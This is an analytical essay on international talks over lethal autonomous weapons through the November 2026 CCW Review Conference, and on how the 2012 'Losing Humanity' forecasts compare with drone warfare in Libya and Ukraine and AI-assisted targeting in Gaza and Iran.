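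After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting (automatic transcript: United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The text describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous system, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with them. It also sets out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide, again by consensus, what to do next.

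Almost every delegation praised the result, for different reasons. France welcomed its "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations. The United States liked the paragraphs on human judgment and the description of the weapons, which had "long eluded us". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama wanted practical guidance on how to apply human control and some mention of ethics, both of which were missing. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

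Italy's delegate described the human judgment and control in the text as "exercised directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters because it could cover a commander who chooses a type of target, launches the weapon and never sees what it hits. Schmitt would accept that arrangement, which Docherty wrote her report to rule out.

According to the United Nations transcript, Austria and South Africa wanted the Review Conference to agree a mandate to negotiate, and Austria warned that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. India wanted more time to deliberate and did not want new technology to be stigmatized. The United States proposed several years of work with more meetings, in which states would also share information about their own practice. Russia saw no convincing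 argument for new restrictions, thought the weapons could make war less harmful, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Four days before the opening, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the mid-week tally in its title. The campaign's worldwide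 count of 130 is higher and must include countries outside the CCW, since the treaty has only 128 parties.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Russia had kept out observers too, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally, according to Politico reporting cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

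Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, drafted the compromise with Elmer Schialer Salcedo of Peru. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, and the supporters of a treaty made concessions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as saying that states will settle the instrument's legal form at the end. The experts report back in 2028, so they will probably do much of the drafting in their 2027 meetings.

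The Geneva mandate's verb, "elaborate", is weaker than "negotiate", but it matters less than the type of document the mandate specifies. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. The Geneva mandate, however, specifies only "an instrument", which could be a protocol as binding as the one on blinding lasers or a list of good practices.

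### Progress or failure

Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also saw it as a "significant achievement", though ABC News reported that she allowed for a "glass half full or half empty" reading. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a story Chronicle.lu ran as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

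Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called the deal "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged willing states to take the issue elsewhere.

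The Swiss are right that the mandate has advanced. The Group was to elaborate possible measures in 2021 and elements of an instrument in 2023. It is now to elaborate the instrument itself, in two years instead of the five that Washington wanted. But the campaigners are right about what matters most to them, that no state has accepted a new legal obligation in Geneva after thirteen years of talks, and that Russia or any other party can block a binding text in 2028 just as it could in 2026.

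The obvious way around the veto is to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after consensus talks in Geneva had fallen short. A majority could also begin negotiations through the General Assembly. Even some supporters of a treaty dislike the idea. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, told the preparatory meeting in September that moving the talks risked deepening divisions. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty made elsewhere. Its influence on them would depend on stigma against the weapons, which Human Rights Watch has counted on since the landmine campaign.

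## How the report's forecasts compare with events up to 2026

*Losing Humanity* takes most of its dates from other people, who did not all mean the same thing by autonomy. It attributes the best-known forecast, full autonomy within 20 to 30 years, only to "some military and robotics experts". The last two predictions in the table are the report's own.

| Forecast | Whose it was | Outcome by December 2026 |
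|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042) | Some military and robotics experts | Too late by the report's own definition; still open for machines that hunt people among civilians |
| Artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, in 5 to 15 years (2016 to 2026) | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | About right |
| Autonomous swarms by 2025 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Partly right: small groups of drones coordinate, under human orders |
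| "Full-autonomy packages" by 2020 | A US Army roadmap | Wrong: the Army's armed drones and experimental combat vehicles still had human operators |
| Strong AI to remain science fiction for perhaps 100 years | Noel Sharkey | Open until about 2112, but probably far too long |
| Robotics to outpace AI | *Losing Humanity* | Wrong in general, right about weapons |
| The United States, Israel and European countries to field such weapons first | *Losing Humanity* | Mostly wrong: the main cases since 2012 come from Turkey, Ukraine and Russia, though Israel already had the Harpy |

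Sharkey used "strong AI" to mean machines that match human intelligence. General-purpose AI models now equal or beat experts at many intellectual tasks, and the heads of several leading AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years. The Ministry of Defence's forecast was much closer than Sharkey's, though its dates would have looked rash to most researchers in 2012.

Docherty worried that machines able to fight would arrive before software able to comply with the law, and in war they did. Cheap drones now carry recognition software good enough to hit a truck, but nobody has shown that it can apply the rules on protecting civilians. In civilian life, software advanced faster than robotics, and AI models learned to write programs while robots still struggled with housework.

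### The X-47B and Taranis

The report cited two stealth aircraft as signs of what was coming. One of them, the US Navy's X-47B, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in July 2013 and refuelled itself in the air in 2015, both in public tests. It controlled its own flight, but humans set the mission, and it never carried weapons. In 2016 the Navy dropped its plan for an armed successor and ordered an unmanned tanker instead.

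Britain's Taranis drone first flew in 2013, over the Australian desert. BAE Systems designed it to find targets itself but attack only with a human's permission. It only ever simulated attacks, and it never went into production. Most of what is known about its behaviour comes from BAE and the Ministry of Defence.

Neither aircraft led to the weapon that Docherty feared. Autonomy in attacks has advanced fastest in drones that cost a tiny fraction as much, built by countries and companies that her report barely mentions.

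### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely publicised candidate for a killer robot was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces allied to Libya's government routed the troops of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) quotes the panel as saying that the autonomous ones "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

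If the drones flew in that mode, humans chose when and where to release them but left the choice of targets to the software. But the Kargu-2 also works under manual control, as KPBS (2021) noted, and the panel's wording doesn't establish which mode the operators used. The panel attributes the attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", so ordinary drones may have done the damage. "Programmed to attack" describes how someone set up the weapon, not what it hit, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a pilot was involved.

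The panel did not explicitly say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. According to an article reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it wrote in another paragraph that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from drones and autonomous weapons together. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took this to imply deaths. A Utrecht University commentary called the panel's account tentative and noted that it mentions the use of such a weapon in only a few lines.

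The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM had advertised a drone that selects its targets by machine learning and can work in groups of 20. After the headlines, the company's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The episode is good evidence that a weapon sold as autonomous was on a battlefield in 2020, but not that it chose a human target there.

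### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Jamming is the main reason for using autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A small attack drone usually needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres of the flight, when the drone drops low and approaches the enemy's jammers.

Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the link goes dead. Older fire-and-forget missiles work in much the same way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Her estimate doesn't cover whether the pilot marked the right target. Terminal guidance is widely used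 and well documented. It falls outside the 2012 definition because a human selects the target and the software only guides the drone to it.

Other drones look for targets themselves. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator any more"), a Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's forces, quotes praise for software that picks out a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it. If the pilot then approves the attack, a human still decides. But in October 2023 the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout told New Scientist that the drone, which recognises 64 types of Russian military equipment, had already attacked without an operator on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets on its own using an American-designed chip.

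In both cases, humans would have chosen the area and the types of target, and the machine would have chosen the particular truck or gun. The documentation is much weaker than it is for terminal guidance. Both accounts come from interested parties, a company with a product to sell and Russia's enemy. Wreckage can show that a drone carried the necessary computer, but not whether the computer or a pilot chose the final target.

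LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Stopping the development is no longer possible", 2026) reported in October that the use of AI-guided drones in the war was growing. But a survey of the technology published a month earlier by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

A drone can also resist jamming with a human still in control if it trails a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the front line as "increasingly held by machines", but that doesn't mean the machines choose what to attack.

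### Swarms

Drones in a swarm share information and divide the work among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) called "swarm" one of the most overused terms in the war, because people routinely apply it to Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones. A standard Shahed flies to coordinates that a human entered before launch, so hundreds of them flying at once are a barrage rather than a swarm.

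Drone swarms exist on a small scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and sometimes with eight. Soldiers chose the target and authorised the attack, while the drones worked out the order in which to strike. The evidence comes from the company and from soldiers who used the system. Critics in 2012 worried about much larger swarms, with too many drones for anyone to supervise.

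### Whether the main forecast has come true

By the report's own definition, the forecast was out of date when Docherty repeated it, because Israel's Harpy already selected its own targets.

A stricter test would require a mobile weapon that recognises ordinary military targets by sight, whereas the Harpy homes in on radar signals. Such weapons probably entered combat between 2020, when the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and 2025, when Ukraine described the V2U. Even 2025 is seven years before the earliest date forecast. It is still unclear how often anyone has used these weapons without a pilot.

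No army is reliably documented as routinely using the weapon that most worried Docherty, a machine that hunts people among civilians. The forecast could still prove accurate for this kind of weapon, because the forecast period doesn't begin until 2032. Under Britain's old definition, which required a humanlike grasp of intent, nobody can yet measure how far off the experts were, in either direction, because no such weapon is in service.

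### What machines can recognise

Docherty argued that a machine could not tell civilians from fighters because it could not read their intentions. Most of the field evidence concerns an easier task, identifying objects. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, gives figures for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, who are therefore wrong about one time in six. Bloomberg had already published the same figures in 2024 and added that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since.

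Recognition can also fail when people try to defeat it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers trained a system to detect approaching people and then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed the moving box, but the system had learned only what walking people look like.

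General-purpose AI models do much better at inferring what people think. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave language models and 1,907 people the same written tests. GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at spotting when someone had unwittingly given offence. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would very probably describe the scene in Docherty's example correctly if shown a clear photograph of the two children with toy guns and their frightened mother.

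This is strong evidence against her claim that only a being with human emotions could read such a scene, but weaker evidence about what the weapons in use can do. A large model runs on powerful computers, which a drone can't reach once it loses its radio link. The drone then has to rely on a small onboard processor and a moving, often blurred picture. These are enough to label shapes as "vehicle" or "person" but not to work out why the person is running.

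Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier pleaded with the operators of a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera. They understood, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and took him prisoner. A drone that had locked onto him and was flying itself would have needed to recognise the gestures as a surrender and break off the attack. No army appears to have published error rates for autonomous weapons in recognising surrender or telling civilians from fighters in combat.

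### Approving what a machine proposes

The report warned that automation bias could make operators reluctant to overrule a weapon they were supervising. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Automation bias therefore exists but is not inevitable, and training may reduce it. However, the participants were members of the public, not officers under pressure to approve strikes.

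The most serious wartime allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a sample, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let staff act on its output with little review. One described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

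If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Without the military's records, outsiders cannot establish how much checking took place.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*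 (2026) reported that the monitoring group Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name and put the toll at up to 168. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but Iran had fenced it off and made it a school more than a decade earlier.

The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gave a similar account of a missed note and systems that did not share data. All this happened before any AI recommended the target.

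Accounts of the software's role differ. In March 2026, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind a target list compiled over decades. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which works inside Maven, had apparently played no decisive role.

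In October, Bloomberg's sources in the internal review described a larger role for the software. They said military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had reduced, never assessed the site. EconoTimes, which summarised these findings, noted that Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

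These accounts are compatible. People left a false entry in the records, the software passed it on, and reviewers failed to catch it. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether they would have caught it on a paper list. Lawfare argues that bad data probably caused the strike and that AI makes such errors happen faster and on a larger scale. The scale, at least, is well attested. The Decoder put the number of targets suggested on the first day at about 1,000. But the reports that overconfidence in Maven was a cause rest on unnamed sources, while the outdated record has much broader support.

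Both cases suggest that Docherty's 2012 warning about weak supervision was sound but applied to more systems than her definition covered. Her rule includes only machines that fire by themselves unless someone stops them. Lavender and Maven need a human's approval before anyone attacks, so they count as "in the loop," the category the report treated as safest. Yet an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may exercise no more judgment than one who has half a second to stop a gun from firing.

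The need for approval does make it easier to find someone to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for accountability within the US military and quoted Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, who said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check might well have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings, but reviewers would then depend on software both to propose a target and to confirm it.
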